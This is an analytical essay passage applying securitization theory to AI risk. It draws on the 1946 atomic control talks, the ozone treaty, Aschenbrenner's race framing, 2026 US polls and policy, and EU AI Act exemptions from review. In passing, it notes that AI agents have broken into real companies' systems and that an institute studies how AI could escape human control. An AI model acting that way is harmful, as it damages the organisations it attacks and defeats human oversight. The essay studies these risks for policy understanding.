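The Biological Weapons Convention shows that rivals can agree even during a cold war. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed the convention in 1972. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The treaty was a diplomatic success, but it is much less clear that it removed the danger.

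Sears's case study of AI predates the best-known claims about it. He died two months before CAIS published its statement, so his findings cannot show whether the many warnings since then have succeeded or failed.

### Atomic energy in 1946

Attempts to macrosecuritize the atomic bomb began before anyone had used it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Both leaders chose secrecy. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned publicly for international control. The title of their federation's 1946 book, *One World or None*, sums up their case.

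Governments took up the idea quickly. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 by its first resolution.

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, then chaired a committee to prepare the American government's plan. The committee turned to a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, who had run a large government-owned power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the board's ideas. The advisers concluded that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because civilian and weapons programmes use much the same materials and skills. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and operate all the dangerous plants. National governments would then have no innocent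 reason to run such a plant, so a government that seized or built one would immediately alert the others.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch toughened it by adding punishments for violators and insisting that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead". Lewis-Jones places this line at the head of his article. Baruch's speech was a complete securitizing move on behalf of humanity. He named a mortal danger and proposed a way out that would have overridden rules states normally rely on to protect their sovereignty.

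The main quarrel was over the order of the steps. In Baruch's plan, the new authority would first take control of mines and plants everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and that the veto remain. Baruch's order required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had the bomb, while Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before they could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

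Meanwhile, both governments prepared for the talks to fail. The American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July. In August Truman signed a law that stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. At the end of December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks continued without agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

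Sears's three conditions fit these events well. The balance of power was unstable because one side had a weapon that the other was racing to build. The scientists had prestige but little control over policy. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations about the history of the bomb, addresses what the leaders believed. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author's summary of that article, reports that Truman was "only half persuaded" that atomic weapons needed international control, and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

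But the quarrel over the order of steps suggests another explanation: the plan failed because neither side had a way to make its promises credible. Even if Truman and Stalin had both feared for humanity more than for their own countries, each would still have had to trust the other to keep the bargain during the months when only one side had given something up. On this view, a stronger appeal to humanity's interests would not have helped much. The two explanations are compatible, since leaders who see a rival as the main threat are also less willing to risk trusting it. The events of 1946 alone are not enough to establish which mattered more.

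### How dangerous technology becomes permanent

The 2026 article also discusses timing. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened all of humanity and whether they required extraordinary measures. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances, armed forces and military doctrines around the bomb that were hard to undo. This is an instance of the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a society can easily control a technology while it is new but learns why it should only after control has become difficult.

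The author asks why nuclear weapons remain in place even though their danger is well known. Many people believe that they make major wars less frequent, but far more destructive if one does break out. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, to take an illustrative figure, a president who serves for four years would face a risk of about 4 per cent, but the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent. Each generation enjoys most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones, which face the same temptation. The author calls this a "tragedy of the uncommons", because rare disasters get less attention than they deserve, even when they could be apocalyptic.

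Voters do not seem to make this calculation deliberately. In surveys, many Americans and Russians gave nuclear war a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few called it one of their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found two reasons in 1986. People thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, and they felt they could do nothing about it.

The author is more tentative about AI. Many researchers treat superintelligence as a *transition risk*, a danger that passes once developers have made such systems reliably do what people intend. Nuclear weapons are a *state risk*, because the danger lasts as long as the weapons do. The argument about lock-in applies to AI only if AI is at least partly a state risk. The author suggests that it might be, because making AI safe could be a long and messy process rather than a single achievement, and because a solution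 might not last. Each company or government could then reasonably accept the risk of building a slightly more capable system, even though these risks add up to a very large one.

The comparison with the bomb is weaker when it comes to ownership and use. Governments owned the bomb from the beginning, and it had hardly any use outside war, whereas companies sell AI to millions of people for ordinary work. This commercial use could make AI harder to withdraw than the bomb, but it also gives the public far more experience of the technology and its faults.

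### The ozone layer

States handled the damage to the ozone layer much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a cut in CFC production. They tightened it repeatedly until it required a nearly complete phase-out. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty and paid for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, although the hole over Antarctica will probably not close until after mid-century.

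The Montreal Protocol supports Sears's claim that protecting humanity requires agreement among the great powers, but it offers less support for the idea that a claim about human survival produces that agreement. States negotiated the treaty, ratified it in the usual way and argued at length about costs and timetables. Nobody broke or suspended any rules, so the case looks like normal politics, or at most riskification, sped up by a frightening scientific finding.

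CFCs also gave no country an advantage over its enemies. A government that stopped producing them lost some money, and substitutes soon reduced even that loss, so hardly anyone had a reason to make a competing claim about national survival. But a state that renounced the bomb while its rival did not could lose a war. The military value of a technology may thus explain both why leaders frame it as a national matter and why they refuse to give it up. With only ten cases, Sears's history can hardly show whether the national framing itself contributes to the refusal or whether military value accounts for both. AI seems closer to the bomb than to CFCs in its military value.

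### From the danger of AI to the danger of China

In the history of the bomb, two claims competed for the same audience. With AI, one claim can also lead to the other. Someone warns that superintelligence would be powerful enough to overwhelm humanity. A listener who accepts this may conclude that whoever controls it could overwhelm any opponent, and then that the worst outcome would be for an enemy to control it first. The listener still accepts the speaker's estimate of how powerful AI will be, but now sees the enemy as the threat and their own country as the referent object.

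In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence within years and thinks it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. He writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He worries most that China or another adversary will steal a model able to automate AI research just before progress accelerates sharply. He wants the American government to take charge through a national effort he calls "the Project", and dismisses a pause in development as "clearly not the way".

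Critics who read Aschenbrenner's essay through securitization theory point to its vocabulary. The phrase "national security" appears 31 times and the word "humanity" 6 times. Of the seven uses of "existential", three concern an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly concerns a danger that AI poses to humanity. When Aschenbrenner mentions a duty to humanity, he puts the duty to the free world first.

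Word counts are a crude measure, as they were in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study of American texts. Aschenbrenner devotes a whole chapter to controlling superintelligent systems, and a writer can discuss that problem at length without using the word "humanity". The counts support the narrower conclusion that he mostly uses the language of survival for the contest with China and discusses control of AI as a technical problem that he expects researchers to solve.

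That optimism is important to his argument. He argues that a lead of one or two years would let the United States spend, say, six extra months on safety research at the critical moment, whereas a lead of one or two months would not. Anyone who shares his confidence that researchers can solve the problem within months, and his belief that China will not slow down, will find this plan sensible.

His critics reply that a government in such a race may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb, but continued after Allied intelligence concluded in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for this reason, but almost none of his colleagues followed him. A lead is useful for safety only if leaders are willing to give up part of it, which will be hard if they have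 told the public for years that the country's survival depends on staying ahead.

The critics also find a military danger in Aschenbrenner's own premises. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence and Chinese leaders knew it, they would have a motive to attack before the American project finished. American leaders would have the same motive if China were ahead. However, if both governments saw this risk, they might prefer an agreement under which neither builds superintelligence. Such an agreement could be easier to reach than the one Baruch proposed, because neither side yet has a superintelligence to give up.

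### Rivalry as a fact

Defenders of the national framing object that securitization theory overstates the effect of words. They argue that the United States and China would compete over AI even if no one had called it an existential threat, as they do over trade, chips and ships. The atomic case gives this objection some weight, since Stalin's bomb programme was well under way before any speeches at the United Nations. Sears accepted part of the objection when he included the distribution of power among his three conditions.

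But even when a rivalry is real, leaders have to interpret it before they act on it, and they often get it wrong. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the end of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, yet it went on to build a much larger missile force.

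Rivalry also doesn't determine a single policy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, while American troops were fighting in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming their opponents. If competition alone determined what governments do, they would have signed neither. The objection therefore refutes the claim that better language would make the rivalry disappear, but not the more modest claim that leaders have some choice in how they treat a shared danger and that how people present the danger to them affects that choice.

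Another reply is that some national measures protect everyone, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue about guarding AI models against theft. Anyone who steals the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, can run the system without its developer's safeguards. Better protection would even help advocates of a slowdown, because a company's pause does little for safety if someone else has a copy of its model and keeps working.

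Aschenbrenner's critics concede that stronger cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights are useful, but add that governments can require both through ordinary legislation, without treating AI as a matter of national survival. This seems right for preventing theft. Protecting the nation and protecting humanity become different aims when officials extend secrecy from the weights to research results, accidents and tests. A company can secure its weights and still let independent scientists examine the model, but a secret military project probably wouldn't give them access, and outsiders would know less about whether the system was safe.

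### Who speaks for humanity

In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's 2020 article, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that talking only about humanity is a safe alternative to making claims about the nation. (Corry also developed the concept of riskification.) Humanity cannot speak for itself, so somebody has to decide who belongs to it, what threatens it and what others may do to protect it. Following Schmitt, they argue that whoever decides these things takes on the role of a sovereign. They fear the rise of a "global security elite" that works within existing hierarchies between states and extends them.

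Hobson and Corry draw on a long history in which European powers committed violence, in the name of civilisation, against peoples they classed as savages who belonged to nature. They also object that talk of a single humanity hides large inequalities in who creates extreme risks and who is exposed to them. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) similarly argue that the dominant approach to the academic study of existential risk rests on values that most people do not share, although its supporters often speak for humanity as a whole.

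Hobson and Corry's most dramatic example is the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it unless that civilisation has unusually strong protections. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home. To survive such a discovery, states would need to stop almost every person who might misuse it. One option he describes is constant surveillance of everybody, with wearable devices and officers ready to intervene. Hobson and Corry take this as an example of how an uncritical embrace of security thinking can lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing".

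Bostrom's argument is conditional. He doesn't claim to have shown that the urn contains such a black ball, and he discusses the dangers of surveillance himself. He also proposes his extreme remedy because, in his example, anybody could cause the disaster cheaply. Training the most capable AI systems currently requires enormous data centres and scarce chips, so a regulator can watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. If training becomes cheaper and easier to hide, as Miotti fears, the pressure to watch ordinary people will grow. Hobson and Corry's warning about surveillance is therefore much stronger if dangerous AI becomes cheap.

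Their point about who decides also applies to nations, because presidents define the nation and name its enemies. However, a president usually answers to voters, courts and a legislature, while nobody elected a spokesperson for humanity. But a spokesperson for humanity, such as a scientist who warns of extinction, usually has no police to command and, as Vuori's remarks on global emergencies suggest, no emergency law to invoke.

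The claim to be saving humanity becomes a serious danger when a powerful state adopts it. Vuori observes that speakers who use macrosecuritization often hide who is making the claim, which lends moral weight to their own narrower interests. Non-proliferation, for example, suits those who already have the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably made everyone safer, but it also allowed five states to keep weapons that it denied to the rest. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that apocalyptic language increasingly leads to risk management and non-proliferation, at the expense of disarmament or preventive bans.

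Hobson and Corry's short conceptual commentary leaves open whether a global security claim would bring necessary collective action or erode normal politics. *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation* is more hopeful. It argues for judging securitization by its referent object, and credits securitization with addressing global threats that international society would otherwise ignore. But two proposals by Miotti, both invoking humanity, show that the referent object can't settle the matter alone. His 2023 plan for a single AI consortium would give its managers the kind of discretion that Hobson and Corry fear. His later proposal, a ban on superintelligence, is less exposed to their objection because it would leave no such project for anyone to run and would bind the strongest states along with the rest. Those states would probably still decide, however, when to impose sanctions on a country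 that broke the ban.

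## Whether governments and publics have accepted the claim

A warning that AI threatens humanity or the nation can change policy only if somebody with power accepts it. Voters can punish a politician who suspends a regulation. Legislatures can grant or refuse emergency powers, and presidents and ministers can use powers they already hold. Security agencies need much less public agreement because they can classify information and redirect staff within their existing budgets.

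Each audience would therefore show its acceptance differently. The public would have to tell pollsters that AI threatens survival and that the government may go beyond its usual limits. A legislature would vote for exceptional powers, an executive would cite the danger as its reason for using them, and an agency would change what it does. The loose test of success requires only that the audience think exceptional measures would be warranted, while the strict test also requires somebody to take them.

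### What Americans tell pollsters

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that fear of AI could make officials' use of emergency powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. As evidence of this fear, it cited a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity and another 46 per cent thought this "significantly or moderately likely".

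These figures match a survey that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the firm questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The 46 per cent combines the 20 per cent who called the risk "significant" with the 26 per cent who called it moderate. The top answer, which Cato quotes as "it is almost certain to happen", describes likelihood, but the next two describe the size of a risk. Someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of extinction could reasonably call that significant without thinking it likely. Cato's paraphrase therefore makes the public sound more fatalistic than it was.

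Voters on both sides share the fear. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of both Trump and Harris voters chose the top answer. The timing may have raised the numbers, because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned with a public warning, and Amodei had published his call to slow down the day before the survey began.

Other polls give very different results. The Argument (2026), an American magazine, published a survey in June in which 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, reported by Android Central, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would "destroy humanity". The gap probably doesn't reflect a real fall over eight months, because the polls used different wording and samples, and people with no settled view are easily swayed by the options they are given.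 Concern seems to have risen over the longer term. In 2023 YouGov found that 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, while Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a threat to human survival.

People can believe in a danger without treating it as a security problem, which in Wæver's sense comes before all others. Only 6 per cent of The Argument's respondents placed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not place AI in their top two. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for people who don't see AI's effects in their own lives. The survey took place before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so AI may rank higher now.

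The public also mostly wants ordinary measures. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent preferred to pause development and 31 per cent to continue it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. A legislature could do all of this under its normal rules. Legislatures also normally provide guardrails, though Cato quotes Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, who said that "we should listen" when experts ask for them, as an example of panic shaping policy.

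The claim about the nation has weaker support, although the result depends on how pollsters present the choice. The figure below for Politico's question about falling behind comes from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its other figures from the poll match those in the Express Tribune. The Reuters/Ipsos result comes from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the AP-NORC result comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

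| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | For caution | For the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, mid-September | Accept falling behind other countries for safer AI, or accept risk to keep the lead | 43% | 37% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Which matters more, safe and responsible development or staying ahead | 73% | 23% |
| AP-NORC, October | Whether each is highly important: human control; competing with China | About 80% | Slightly under half |

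Only Politico told respondents that the United States could lose its lead by putting safety first, and its poll found no majority for caution. The CBS News poll also found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China. People can hold this view and still want a slowdown if they expect China to slow down too. Politicians who promise a slowdown without explaining what China would do should therefore not rely on the 73 per cent.

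### The White House

On 10 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, but he was concerned that the country would be in a very bad position "if we don't win AI" (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, The New York Times).

Sanger and Volz contrast this with the years after September 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act even on a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists would help al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, now puts the chance of mass extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, and the White House has done very little in response. The size of the estimated risk doesn't decide who accepts a claim. Al-Qaeda was a human enemy that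 had just killed almost 3,000 people, so officials didn't need a forecast to believe it would attack again.

Former officials said some people in the Trump administration want to do more about AI safety but don't want to cross the president. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, described "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He also said technology executives had called Trump to object to possible policies, some of which the administration then changed or dropped.

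By the end of September the White House was more active. On 29 September leading AI companies agreed with Trump on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* describes as a voluntary framework for safety controls and external audits. Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 that day, which, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

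Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him arguing that being first would make those dangers easier to deal with. Clayton thus accepts that AI carries risks but treats American leadership as the remedy, much as Aschenbrenner does.

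In November, the Department of Justice announced its own task force, which the law firm Bracewell describes in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The founding memorandum says that American leadership must "be safeguarded against compromise" and names foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters as the threats. It also calls for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". That same month, the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's head promised "decisive military superiority across every domain". But existing programmes continue, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) cites Marine Corps guidance that the new name does not change the rules on security, purchasing or responsible use.

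All of these steps are presented as protecting the nation's lead, but without quite claiming that the nation will perish if it loses that lead. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that by treating technological primacy as a matter of national security, the administration can oppose a slowdown as strategically dangerous. That seems right. The claim has been more useful to the White House for resisting a proposed slowdown than for obtaining new powers.

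### Congress

Lawmakers and aides told Sanger and Volz that until September most members of Congress had encountered AI through voters' anger about data centres. Earlier efforts to examine the technology had produced little beyond hearings and alarmed statements. No single committee is responsible for AI, since it affects jobs, the armed forces and much else. Coxon's resignation prompted Democrats and some Republicans to propose investigations, but the House was in recess until November. The bill by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence shows that some members accept the claim that AI threatens humanity. Members of both parties take competition with China seriously, although many may see it more as a matter of trade and jobs than of national survival.

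### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. It has continued to study how AI could escape human control, and in July 2025 it launched a programme to fund research on alignment.

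In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, which is close to Wæver's own worry about the word "security". The centre still tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks include checking foreign systems for back doors and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

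The renaming of the two institutes is the kind of administrative shift that interests the Paris School, because both now define their work largely in terms of criminals, weapons and hostile states. Neither government broke a rule by making the change. A new name can be a poor guide to an institute's work, since the British institute continued its research on loss of control under the heading of security.

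### China

Chinese leaders are a source of security claims about AI as well as an audience for them. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng treated the central government as the securitizing actor, and local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public as the audience it wanted to mobilise. Zeng traced the security language to old anxieties about technological weakness and to the regime's concern for its own safety, and thought that great-power rivalry had strengthened this language. He also argued that it could undermine China's aims for AI, even though it helped to win over people at home.

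Zeng identified the nation and Communist Party rule as the referent objects. Beijing has since acknowledged a wider danger. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and Axios reported on 25 September that the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI. The American side also announced a channel for reporting incidents. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Governments can agree to talk while each still sees the other as the main threat, so the dialogue is weak evidence that either has accepted the claim that AI is an existential threat to humanity.

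### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

In March 2025 many writers on AI policy assumed that national security agencies would soon take charge of the technology. One example was *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that security agencies were far from certain to take charge. He used "securitisation" to mean a gradual shift of control over AI from civilian and commercial hands to the national security world. Such a shift can happen without any claim about survival, so his argument is more about how institutions behave than about acceptance in the Copenhagen School's sense.

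As evidence, he pointed to how little governments had changed their behaviour. AI contracts made up a tiny part of the American defence budget, and he saw no sign that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in terms of civilian risks and benefits, although he could easily have boasted of its military value. In China, the Communist Party treated AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

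Leicht's point about American rhetoric is now out of date. The country's top intelligence official leads its AI policy, the Pentagon promises military superiority through "Super Intelligence", and intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report cited by Outlook India. But private companies still build and pay for the most capable systems. By Leicht's own measure, control, AI has moved some way towards the security world but is far from a Manhattan Project.

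Leicht expected commercial and political barriers to slow any government takeover. Companies were developing advanced AI through products that people pay for, so the state didn't need to fund it. Venture capitalists might stop investing if the government took over, and competition between American companies already drove progress. He also thought that current systems had much less military than economic value, partly because armed forces need more reliable systems. A takeover would also be expensive and intrusive, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted neither. Phones, computers and the internet had all become strategically important without coming under military control.

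He allowed that an external shock could overcome these barriers. The attack on Hugging Face was such a shock, but the White House responded with voluntary agreements, so the political barrier seems to have held. The executives' telephone calls that Garcia described are an example of the same barrier. It also blocks regulation, so it offers safety advocates little comfort. The claim about limited military value has held up worst, since AI agents have now broken into real companies' systems.

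Leicht argued that several groups made the predictions because they gained from them. Leading developers could use close ties to the government to keep out new competitors. Defence companies could win contracts, and safety advocates could appeal to Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product but might want a strategic one to be reliable. Some people said "the government will step in" as shorthand for "this will be a very big deal". Others then adjusted their plans to the expected change, money and policy followed, and the prediction came closer to being true without any debate about whether it should. Leicht joked about the rush to rename the safety institute a few weeks after Britain had done so.

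The events of 2026 fit this mechanism but do not confirm it. Agencies across the government adopted a new vocabulary within weeks, but they did so on the president's orders. Models also became much more capable, and officials might have taken a greater interest even if nobody had predicted that they would. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find officials who acted because they expected others to. The safety advocates' gamble seems to have gone badly so far, because the administration adopted the language of national security without the regulation that was supposed to come with it.

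Leicht gave five reasons for caution about a rapid shift:

- Officials could dismiss outside experts by citing secrets and withdraw decisions from democratic oversight.
- Secrecy, contracts and budgets would be very hard to reverse.
- Other countries would have less access to AI, which could cause instability and even war.
- The American industry could lose the competition and investment that had made it successful.
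- A military race could lead developers to cut corners on safety.

The first deserves the most attention now that an intelligence chief leads the policy, but his task force also includes the head of the consumer protection agency and is instructed to consult the public. It is too early to test the second and third. The fourth hasn't happened, since companies remain in charge. The last depends on whether governments waive reviews to win.

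### Distant and familiar AI

Some kinds of AI may be easier to present to officials and voters as a threat than others. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) distinguishes commercial systems, which it calls low artificial general intelligence (AGI), from state systems built for defence and intelligence, which it calls high AGI. It relies on construal-level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things in concrete detail. Engineers who work with a commercial model every day know its faults and benefits, so they weigh any claim that it threatens civilisation against their own experience. Almost nobody has direct experience of a rival's secret military AI, so people offer little resistance to such a claim about it.

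Max names three conditions that help turn commercial AI into a security matter: systems become capable enough to offer a decisive military advantage, security agencies gain control over information, and wider rivalry prepares people to accept the claim. The second condition can reinforce itself, because a state that classifies its most advanced projects keeps people from gaining experience that might have contradicted the alarm.

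Max's argument is conceptual, and he calls for empirical tests. It fits the Chinese threat well, since few Americans know what China's military AI can do, but it doesn't fit the fear of extinction. Over a thousand employees of frontier companies, who know commercial AI better than anyone, signed the July letter. Public concern also seems to have grown as AI became part of ordinary life. Max could reply that the employees fear future systems, which are still distant from everyone.

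Jain and Yank-Jacobs predict nearly the opposite, that people will take the danger seriously once they see AI's effects for themselves. Both views could be right if a distant threat is easy to believe in but hard to care about. That would explain why so many of The Argument's respondents expected extinction but still ranked other issues above it.

### Verdicts

| Audience | Threat to humanity, loose test | Threat to humanity, strict test | Threat to the nation, loose test | Threat to the nation, strict test |
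|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Partly | No | Weakly | No |
| Congress | Some members only | No | Unclear | No |
| White House | No | No | Probably | Not through the steps of autumn 2026 |
| American security agencies | No public sign | No public sign | Yes | Secrecy prevents a verdict |
| British government | Accepts a risk, not an emergency | No | Accepts a risk, not an emergency | No |
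| Chinese leadership | Acknowledges a shared danger | No | Yes, on Zeng's account | Hard to apply |

The public only partly passes the loose test, because most people believe in the danger but ask for regulation. A vote for safety standards does not show that the voter would let a president suspend them. The White House probably passes, but Trump and Clayton speak of a bad position and a high risk, which an analyst could read as a claim about advantage instead of survival. Max would be less cautious, since he counts the 2022 American export controls on advanced chips as successful securitization. But the government imposed those controls under existing export law, so they fail the strict test.

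The strict test is hard to apply in China because courts and legislators place few limits on the party leadership, which makes it difficult to say when a measure breaks the normal rules.

In the United States, the public is more receptive to the claim of a threat to humanity, while the executive is more receptive to the claim of a threat to the nation. The second claim is less popular, but it has more immediate influence over safety reviews because the executive can waive them.

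## How a security claim can lead to waived review

No federal law in the United States requires a private company to have an AI model assessed before releasing it, so a president has no such review to waive. The reviews that officials could set aside come from European product law, the rules for federal agencies that use AI, state statutes, and the promises of AI companies.

"Review" can refer to two different procedures. A safety review of a model examines what the model can do, such as help someone attack a power grid, and how well its safeguards work. An environmental or permitting review of a data centre examines the building's effects on air, water, wildlife and neighbours. Skipping the environmental review gets a government more computers sooner, but it does not remove any tests of the models that run on them.

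Governments can also lift a review requirement in several ways. A waiver suspends the requirement in one case but leaves it in force for everyone else. Legislators can exempt a whole category in advance, and whoever created the requirement can usually repeal it. Repeal by the usual procedure is normal politics, even if the people responsible talk about national security.

| Route | Who decides | Ground | How long | Who checks | Use so far |
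|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Nobody; the system's purpose is enough | Exclusively military, defence or national security use | As long as that purpose lasts | National authorities, under national law | Automatic, with no public count |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | A national market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons, including public security | Until the assessment is complete | European Commission and other member states | Hardly possible before December 2027 |
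| US memorandum M-25-21 | An agency's chief AI officer | More risk overall, or an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations | Until revoked | White House budget office; public summaries | No confirmed case on security grounds |
| Repeal of the 2023 reporting duty | President | Removing barriers to American AI | Indefinitely | Congress, by passing a new law | January 2025 |
| US energy emergency | President | Inadequate energy supply | One year, renewable | Congress and courts | Faster permits since 2025 |
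| US data-centre permitting order | President and federal agencies | American leadership in technology | No end date | Courts | Faster permits since 2025 |
| State emergency statutes | Governor | Compliance would hinder the response to a declared emergency | Often 30 days, renewable | Legislature and courts | Often, but no known case for an AI law |

### The European Union's exceptions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a *conformity assessment* for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or identify people by their faces. The provider has to show that the system meets standards, including those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers assess most of these systems themselves.

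Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act if they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a tracking system only to an army doesn't have to follow the Act, but it does if it also sells the system to the border police.

European legislators adopted this exclusion through the ordinary procedure, so an army that relies on it takes no extraordinary measure. The exclusion may still keep more systems from review than any emergency waiver would, because nobody has to declare an emergency, apply for permission or publish a list.

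Article 46 is closer to a true waiver. For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, a national authority may allow a particular high-risk system onto the market before the conformity assessment is finished. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive standards, so the article postpones only the formal procedure. The Commission and other member states then have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the authorisation withdrawn.

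In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission, provided that they request permission during or soon after use. If their request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the results. However, they don't have to share sensitive operational data with the Commission or other countries, which could make an objection harder to argue.

Neither route would let a company skip the tests that the Act requires of the most capable general-purpose models, because those duties are in a separate chapter to which Article 46 does not apply. A model on the scale of Claude or GPT could be exempt only under the national security exclusion, which doesn't cover a product sold to the general public because its purpose clearly isn't exclusively military.

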